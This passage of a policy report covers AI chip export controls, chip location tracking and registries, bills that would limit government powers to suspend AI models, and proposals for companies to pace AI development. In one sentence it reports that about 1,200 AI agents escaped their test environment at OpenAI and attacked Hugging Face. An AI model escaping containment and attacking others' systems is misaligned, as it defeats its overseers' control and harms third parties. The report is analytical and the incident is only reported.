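The sales cap uses cumulative totals, from the chip's first commercial sale in the United States to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China and Macau. The rule's introduction states the cap in units and its binding text states it in processing performance, but the limit is the same for a single model of chip. The allowance for an ageing chip like the H200 will eventually stop growing as American customers move to newer ones.

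The laboratory may test a sample from each shipment. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. The bureau can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time, for any reason, and exporters using that laboratory then lose the easier review until they find another. Officials could therefore hold up sales without refusing a licence.

The bureau expected the rule to lead to about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Seventeen minutes can hardly be enough to collect evidence from a Chinese cloud company about its customers and security, so the real burden is probably much higher.

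### One chip, from sale to trained model

Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 to a cloud company in Hangzhou, which rents it to a start-up to train a model. Nvidia makes the nine certifications to the bureau and forwards the laboratory's test results. The cloud company tells Nvidia how it screens customers, promises to keep out military users, and names the start-up, which Nvidia then lists in its application. Nvidia also has to verify, through the cloud company if necessary, that neither the cloud company nor the start-up will transfer the model's weights without the bureau's permission to an end user not named in the licence. They also may not give military or blacklisted users remote access to the model.

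The bureau can examine Nvidia's sales records in California. It says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. To check in Hangzhou, however, it would need the cloud company's cooperation and probably the Chinese government's. The cloud company can see how many hours the start-up used, but once the start-up has downloaded the weights, neither the cloud company nor Nvidia can normally see who receives a copy. The condition on weights therefore depends mostly on the start-up's honesty and its fear of losing access to more chips.

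The condition's scope is also odd, because it applies only when a company rents out the chips. A developer that buys its own H200s could share its weights freely. Read literally, the condition would stop a developer that rents H200s from publishing open weights without permission, because the licence could not name everyone who might download them. Chinese developers rely heavily on open releases, so enforcing the condition would affect them far more than the sales cap does.

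The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have controlled model weights directly. According to National Law Review, it extended US export law to weights trained anywhere in the world in facilities built around American AI chips. Developers would have had to comply even if they had made no commitments, but officials would have found it just as hard to track where the weights went.

### The conditions Nvidia sets itself

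A supplier can impose conditions without waiting for a government. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them prove the identity and location of their chips when the bureau audits them, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. A year earlier, Tom's Hardware had noted that the software was optional, which limited its usefulness against smuggling.

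TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper family, which lacks this feature.

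The software now covers more than 100,000 processors, out of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in approved countries. The new requirement will raise the figure, but Nvidia has given no start date. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator under inspection runs the reporting software, which is a more basic limit.

Nvidia has also warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. That limit satisfies the bureau's older 50% test, but under the November remote-access rule a large operator would need a licence well before its Chinese clients reached that share.

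Tracking chips burdens honest customers too. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) that customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips.

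### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that they think governments or companies could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote inspection by fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
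| Video tours directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks based on signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
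| Audits of rented computing | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The authors based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test any of the methods. They rated effectiveness against three kinds of adversary: state-linked organisations, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers set up to divert chips. "High" means all three would find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and "low" means an adversary with moderate resources could. A method is called "established" if it is already in use for export controls or in another field, such as nuclear inspection.

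Two of the three methods rated high have no record of use in export control, so those ratings are predictions. The third, on-site inspection, has failed at least once if a 2026 US indictment is correct in alleging that three men affiliated with Super Micro deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the staff present and testing that the equipment works. They do not expect any single method to be foolproof, and suggest using cheap ones continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

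### Inspections, returns and customer checks

Inspections need many trained people, and the bureau has few. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say this would not close the staffing gap. They propose that the bureau accredit private auditors. That could also reduce the objection about commercial secrecy, since a data centre might be more willing to show its layout and customer records to an auditor bound by confidentiality than to a foreign government. No such accreditation system exists yet.

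With random return requests, the bureau would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or similar office. If a tenth of a data centre's chips were missing, a request for 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, the bureau would need to request 299 for the same chance. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors, so removing a few more should cause little disruption. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a genuine chip.

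Before a sale, exporters check customers by collecting details of their ownership structure, directors, sites and intended use and comparing these with US blacklists, often using commercial databases. These checks cost less than inspections and can prevent a bad sale, but they cannot show what happens to the chip afterwards. They also depend on company records that are incomplete in some countries.

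Audits of rented computing measure how much work each cloud customer has done. The calculation is

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s, one fewer than the number that triggers the November rule. Each chip performs up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. In a year at 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the amount at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model. A limit on how many chips a customer uses at once therefore still allows a lot of training over time. A customer may also use several cloud companies, so auditors would need to combine the companies' records. Competing companies will be reluctant to share them, although banks already exchange information to detect fraud.

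### Measuring where a chip is

Location checks based on delay use the fact that signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip returns an answer signed with its own cryptographic key. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A slow response is harder to interpret because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. The verifier has to allow for those delays, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server.

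Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this over mobile networks. On a standard 5G service, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the time limit was 39.28 milliseconds, or about 3,900 kilometres of uncertainty. Their design reduced the gap to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. The design uses a faster type of 5G and puts the radio inside the chip's package, so it would require new chips. The simulation covered only one device on an otherwise idle network.

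The location of existing chips can be checked over the internet instead. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from neighbouring Johor in Malaysia, but it can easily distinguish either from China. The method cannot locate a chip while it is in transit or in a warehouse, when diversion may already be under way.

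Cost is a weak objection to this method. Avellar and Grunewald report costs of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the same underlying study for a total below $1 million over several years. Even $12.5 million is only about 0.01% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

Wrongly rejecting compliant chips could do far more harm. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that one in 1,000 replies from compliant chips arrives too late. A data centre that checked 10,000 chips every hour would get about 240 false rejections a day. Their design gives a chip a short lease each time it passes a check. A chip that fails stops working when its lease expires and resumes after its next successful check, whereas under an earlier design a failed check could disable it permanently.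 But if the mobile network failed for longer than the lease, every chip it served would stop working.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad.

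The department could choose the mechanism, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. These differ greatly in strength, since an attestation may be only a signed statement. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the text mentions "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice.

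The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Rep. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment, but two weeks later it announced that it would itself require location software, which makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to defend.

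A former member of Congress argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that chip-tracking rules will drive buyers to other suppliers. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The article also cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite precedent supports the argument, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence for it. Those shipments were within China, where US rules and Chinese import limits already restrict Nvidia's sales, so they do not show that buyers elsewhere would reject a chip because it reports its location.

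The act had not become law by 5 December. On the morning of 3 December, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)). Later that day, Eastland learned that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman had cleared the act and the MATCH Act for the annual defence bill, which improved the act's prospects. The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers in November but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

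### One state's registry or a shared one

Random returns need a list of which chips exist and who has them, and location checks work better with one. The bureau has only parts of this list. Its licence applications and export filings record what companies shipped, but not what is now at each site. Data centres in one special US programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but most data centres don't have to. Ansari thinks a registry could be built without new research. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips at the most advanced sizes, so manufacturers could register each chip before its first sale.

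The United States could start a registry alone, by making registration a condition of its licences. But it would soon lose track of chips that foreign companies resell, unless their governments cooperated. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed in November that Nvidia servers found in Shanghai had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia, as Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its processors, which suggests that his government lacks this information about chips in its own country. An American registry would show US officials where other countries' computing capacity is, and those countries would get nothing comparable in return.

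A shared registry could combine US export filings with Malaysian import records and Singaporean company records. It would reveal servers that left the United States for Malaysia but never appeared in a Malaysian data centre. If the United States suspected an operator, the operator could use its own government's records to defend itself. But more officials would have access to sensitive data, and a government that profited from lax enforcement could enter its records late or incompletely. Members could expose less data by sharing only serial numbers and countries, but investigators would then have to request customers' names case by case.

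Either kind of registry would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Ansari cites earlier warnings that compute monitoring could leak commercial and strategic information, and that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a registry. With a shared registry, governments can more easily notice misuse by one another, but intruders have more places to break in.

### Features built into future chips

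Ansari reviewed published research on 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and sorted them by readiness, taking the more cautious view where studies disagreed.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, closing cloud accounts |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registries, software location checks |
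| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

The table shows why a condition on a model is much harder to check than one on a chip. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner determined to mislead an inspector could defeat them. The chip can also run code in a protected area and prove to an outsider which code it ran. But as of April 2026 this worked for single processors, while developers train leading models on thousands at once.

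Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Work that began now would therefore take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may make more of its own chips, and American law cannot require features in those. Security flaws are also harder to fix in hardware than in software. If researchers break a cryptographic method built into a chip, the owner may have to replace the chip.

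Off-switches raise the strongest objection. A government cannot now disable chips it has already allowed to be exported. If chips needed a digital licence that had to be renewed regularly, whoever controlled the licences would have the same power over them that a developer has over a hosted model. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia says its location software has no kill switch. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote disabling because it would give whoever controls it great leverage over them.

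Some researchers propose dividing this power among several governments, though nobody has produced a detailed design. The effect would depend on what the governments vote on. If five governments all had to agree to disable a chip, any one of them could prevent a mistaken shutdown, but if all five had to agree to renew the chip's licence, any one of them could shut it down by withholding consent.

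## Legal limits on the power to cut off access

Dividing an off-switch among several governments would require new chips and probably years of negotiation. Legislators could much sooner limit the powers officials already have, by setting out when they may cut off access, what evidence they need and how a company can challenge a decision. These limits would leave the control point with its present holder.

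The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline led to calls for legal limits on the power to cut off access. Four members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to ask how much evidence it had required and what would persuade it to restore access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts" (quoted by S&P Global).

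### The parts of a limited power

With a published standard, developers know in advance what kind of danger would justify a cut-off. The most detailed one available is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Officials can use the emergency power only if a catastrophic risk is "imminent", but the bill defines that only as "present or impending", so the casualty and damage thresholds limit them more than the imminence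 requirement does.

When a separate body makes the technical finding, the officials who want a restriction do not also judge the evidence for it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, is not separate from those officials, because it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the June order.

Notice gives the developer a chance to fix the problem before losing access. A time limit makes officials justify a restriction again or let it lapse. The letter on Nvidia's H20 had no time limit. An appeal lets someone outside the Commerce Department check its reasoning. Adding appeals would be a large change for export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still argue in court that an order is unconstitutional or beyond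 the department's powers.

Narrow targeting means restricting only the dangerous capability or the suspect users. In June, Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports. That could make a narrower order workable next time, although users would have to hand over more personal data.

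Hospitals, power companies and other essential users need to keep their access while officials and the developer argue. In June, officials improvised a list of exempt partners for Mythos after two weeks. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends arranging exemptions in advance, so that national cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries keep their access when others lose it. The list would have to include intermediaries, because a hospital may use a model through another company's software, running on a third company's cloud. In June, customers of the big cloud platforms lost Fable along with everyone else. Each exemption also creates a security risk, because an attacker who steals an exempt user's password can use the model.

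These limits suit hosted models better than other layers. A model developer can use a notice period to repair its safeguards, but a chip buyer can use it to stockpile, as Chinese chipmakers have done with lithography machines.

### Acting first or hearing first

Whether officials should wait for a review depends on how likely the danger is and how much each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm per day if it is real and the model stays available, and C the cost per day of a needless shutdown. Suspending the model during the review is the better choice if

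p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless shutdown costs $20 million a day. If the feared harm is also $20 million a day, officials should suspend the model only if they think the harm is more likely than not. If the feared harm is $1 billion a day, a 2% chance of it is enough. A rule that always required notice before a suspension would therefore be unwise.

The calculation supports a long suspension much less strongly. Officials can test the model within days and replace their first guess with evidence, so a sensible law would make the initial order easy to issue and hard to extend. It would also require officials to write down their reasons, because they choose p and H and could justify almost any order with a large enough H. The cost C may also rise with each suspension, since customers who have lost access once are more likely to leave.

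The formula assumes that officials are honestly trying to prevent harm. In one of Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon, a judge found that they were not. Written findings and appeals protect against such abuse as well as against error.

Legal procedure can also protect dangerous products. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft law Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, which also includes hearings and time limits, so the objection is more to weak powers than to procedure itself.

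### The executive order and the bills in Congress

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up the voluntary arrangement for sharing models before release, expressly rules out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The government had not published its procedures or standards by late June, according to HSF Kramer. The order gives nobody the power to block a model, but officials can use export controls instead. Taking part in the arrangement offers little protection from those controls. Anthropic received the export-control letter even though it had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

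Three bills would create a formal power to block models. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | Who could block a model | On what basis | Who tests | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Nobody | None | Government, if the developer agrees | Models before release |
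| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private organisations | Developing, releasing and internally using models |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Evaluation before release | Private organisations | Releasing advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger, judged against government safety standards | Government staff inside AI companies | Internal and external use of models, and limits on the inputs used to develop them |

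FRONTIER has the most developed review procedure. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

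The Secretary would still make the finding and issue the order. A private verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, but the summary does not list a referral as a condition for the Secretary to act. A model could stay suspended for 135 days, a long time for customers to wait, before the Secretary needed a second written finding.

Under SAFE AI, government evaluators would work inside the companies. This addresses Rep. Josh Gottheimer's objection, reported in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers, but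 warns that requiring models to pass tests before release is effective only if the testing agency has enough staff and tools to keep up.

If the agency falls behind, the outcome depends on whether developers can release models without its approval. Gottheimer's own bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so a shortage of staff would let untested models through. Under a licensing system such as MONITOR's, the developer has to wait for approval, so the same shortage would delay safe models. FRONTIER has a related weakness, because a single official would write its main rules and license its verifiers. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this official's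 position in one line of its definitions.

SAFE AI's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" and due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Officials could therefore halt models long before the government had finished the safety standards meant to guide such decisions, so the act itself would have to limit the emergency power.

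A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials but would not need their consent. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. If Congress passed this bill alongside one of the others, developers would answer to two departments with different tests for a shutdown.

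State governments could add further restrictions. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, but Trahan's November revision would keep more protective state laws. None of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws. That may improve safety, but it also means that limits on federal officials would not bind the states.

None of the bills offers chip buyers or data-centre customers a comparable appeal. SAFE AI comes closest to covering chips and data centres, because it would let CAISI limit a developer's "inputs to the development of frontier models", which might include computing power. Congress is instead trying to tighten chip export controls through the annual defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The AI bills also would not stop a cloud company or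 model developer from closing a customer's account on its own initiative.

All three main bills are at an early stage. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and SAFE AI is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### The June order under a notice-and-review procedure

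In the following hypothetical, the July version of FRONTIER was already law in June 2026, and officials used its emergency procedure instead of export controls.

On Friday 12 June, Lutnick would have had to decide whether there was time to give Anthropic notice. If he had given it 72 hours, the company might not have finished a new classifier by Monday, but it could have blocked all cybersecurity requests in the meantime. People using Fable to draft contracts or write ordinary websites would have noticed little. The danger over that weekend would have depended on whether anyone beyond Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew the jailbreak, and on whether the block worked.

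If Lutnick had judged the danger too imminent to give notice first, both models could still have gone offline that evening, as they did. But he would have had to explain the danger in his order and state what Anthropic must do to end the suspension. With those conditions in writing, Anthropic's engineers could have started the required repair that weekend. In reality, talks had stalled by the following Tuesday.

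If a hearing had followed on 19 June, Lutnick would have had to show that the jailbreak created a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would have presented its tests of weaker models, and could have called the CAISI researchers who, by its account, had praised the original safeguards. The government would have needed evidence that the same gap exposed much more dangerous abilities.

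Anthropic's comparison with other models might not have settled the matter. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic if any customer could get the same help from GPT-5.5. But a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". The government could argue that Congress did not want the availability of one risky model to exempt another.

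If Anthropic had won on 19 June, Fable could have returned about 12 days earlier than it did. If it had lost, the provisional order could have lasted until the 45-day limit on 27 July. The actual controls ended on 30 June, so that limit would have made no difference by itself. Most of the benefit would have come from the notice, the written conditions and the hearing.

Officials might also have been able to avoid the procedure. FRONTIER would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter relied on other grounds, including possible use by foreign military intelligence. Unless Congress also limited export controls on models, the department could argue that it was free to send the same letter again.

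### What a guarantee to another country is worth

Under FRONTIER's procedure, only the developer may ask for a hearing, so a hospital in Lyon or a bank in Toronto would have to rely on Anthropic to defend its access. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that governments without leading AI developers should negotiate for themselves. They recommend agreements like those for supplies of energy and military equipment. These agreements would include published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for a breach. Countries that control something the United States needs, such as ASML's scanners, could ask for these terms in return.

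A state can escape most such promises by invoking national security. The main agreement on trade in goods lets each member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances such as an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States rejects that view. When another panel ruled in 2022 that US steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify for the exception, the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020. The appeal left the ruling without legal effect.

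Woodward and Rogoyski use satellite navigation as an example of a weak assurance. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even less credible, because the models belong to private companies with duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

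A guarantee is more likely to hold if it promises a procedure. A US president is unlikely to give up the power to withdraw a dangerous model from Britain, but might agree to consult British officials first and to keep Britain's cybersecurity agency connected. Britain could tell at once whether the United States had broken such a promise. Congress could write the promise into law so that American courts could enforce it, though a later Congress could repeal it. Pax Silica imposes no duty to consult.

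Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case and that the June order may be an aberration, but argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

### Fallbacks when access fails

In case a guarantee fails, Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. For critical work, they recommend regularly testing the switch to the reserve model.

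A country can run an open model on its own infrastructure without being able to train one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would add less than $10 million per model. By contrast, they put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion.

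The reserve has to include both the weights and the chips to run them, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $550,000, so the eight servers required would cost about $4.4 million, before networking, buildings and electricity. That would pay for one installation, and a whole government would need many.

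Users would also lose some capability. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an open model provides a minimum level of cyber defence but does not match what a well-equipped attacker may have.

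The supply of new open models is uncertain too. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest ones, and China's draft export controls could let officials hold back future releases. In July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. More than 170 technology founders and companies objected, as did a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia. A country that had already lawfully stored the weights would be in a stronger position than one that still had to download them.

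Pooling lets small countries share the cost. The European Union has gone furthest, with its EuroHPC supercomputing partnership and InvestAI, a programme that aims to mobilise €200 billion. InvestAI is meant to support four or five "gigafactories", large AI data centres run by European-led consortia, with about 100,000 processors each. Five would have about 500,000 processors in total, fewer than the 550,000 in a single American installation, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

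EU law also gives cloud customers some protection. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers to help customers move to a competitor, normally within 30 days after a notice period of up to two months. This makes it easier to leave an American cloud before a crisis. But it would have done little for Fable's users, because they had no copy of the model to move.

Most national projects still depend on the United States at some layer. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Europe's gigafactories will also use imported accelerators. A US export ban would stop Europe from adding or replacing chips, but the installed ones would keep running, so this dependence is less immediate than dependence on a hosted model.

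## Joint decisions by companies, coalitions or an international body

A country with its own stored weights and chips can keep running AI models after a cut-off, but it has no say in whether the cut-off happens. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have the holders of chips, data centres or models make decisions jointly. The proposals differ in who votes, what the vote decides, who checks compliance, and what happens to a party that refuses.

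### Common limits among AI companies

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this incident on 12 September when he called on developers to "pace the frontier". He meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities until safety research catches up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed the same day.

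Amodei proposed that each company first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, which it can do alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits, for example on training compute or on using AI to build new AI. The last step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, backed by inspections. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to stop China from overtaking the United States and supports controls on chips, chipmaking machines and distillation. His plan for joint restraint among American companies therefore relies on unilateral controls against Chinese companies.

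On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House Accord on AI safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more specific commitment on 22 November. Developers would promise not to train models beyond a set score on a measure called perplexity until they had reached an agreed milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

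On the same day, Amodei instead outlined a law that would let the government block unsafe models and might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A 90-day wait would allow at most four such generations a year, and a 60-day wait at most six.

Under OpenAI's plan, each company adopts the limit for itself, without a joint vote, and it is left open how anyone would enforce the limit or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Amodei's proposed law could punish a company that refused, but one government would then make the decision.

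*Coordinated pausing*, an earlier scheme by Alaga and Schuett, would have developers pause together after a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. A failed test at one company could then halt work at several others, so the companies would all have to trust each other's testing.

### Whether perplexity can set the limit

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token. Researchers then show it text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ,

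loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so both fall as predictions improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

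Pachocki argues that benchmarks go out of date as models improve, while loss stays informative no matter how much of the research is done by AI. But he concedes that companies measure it on different data, that it does not correspond to any useful task, and that it misses gains made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

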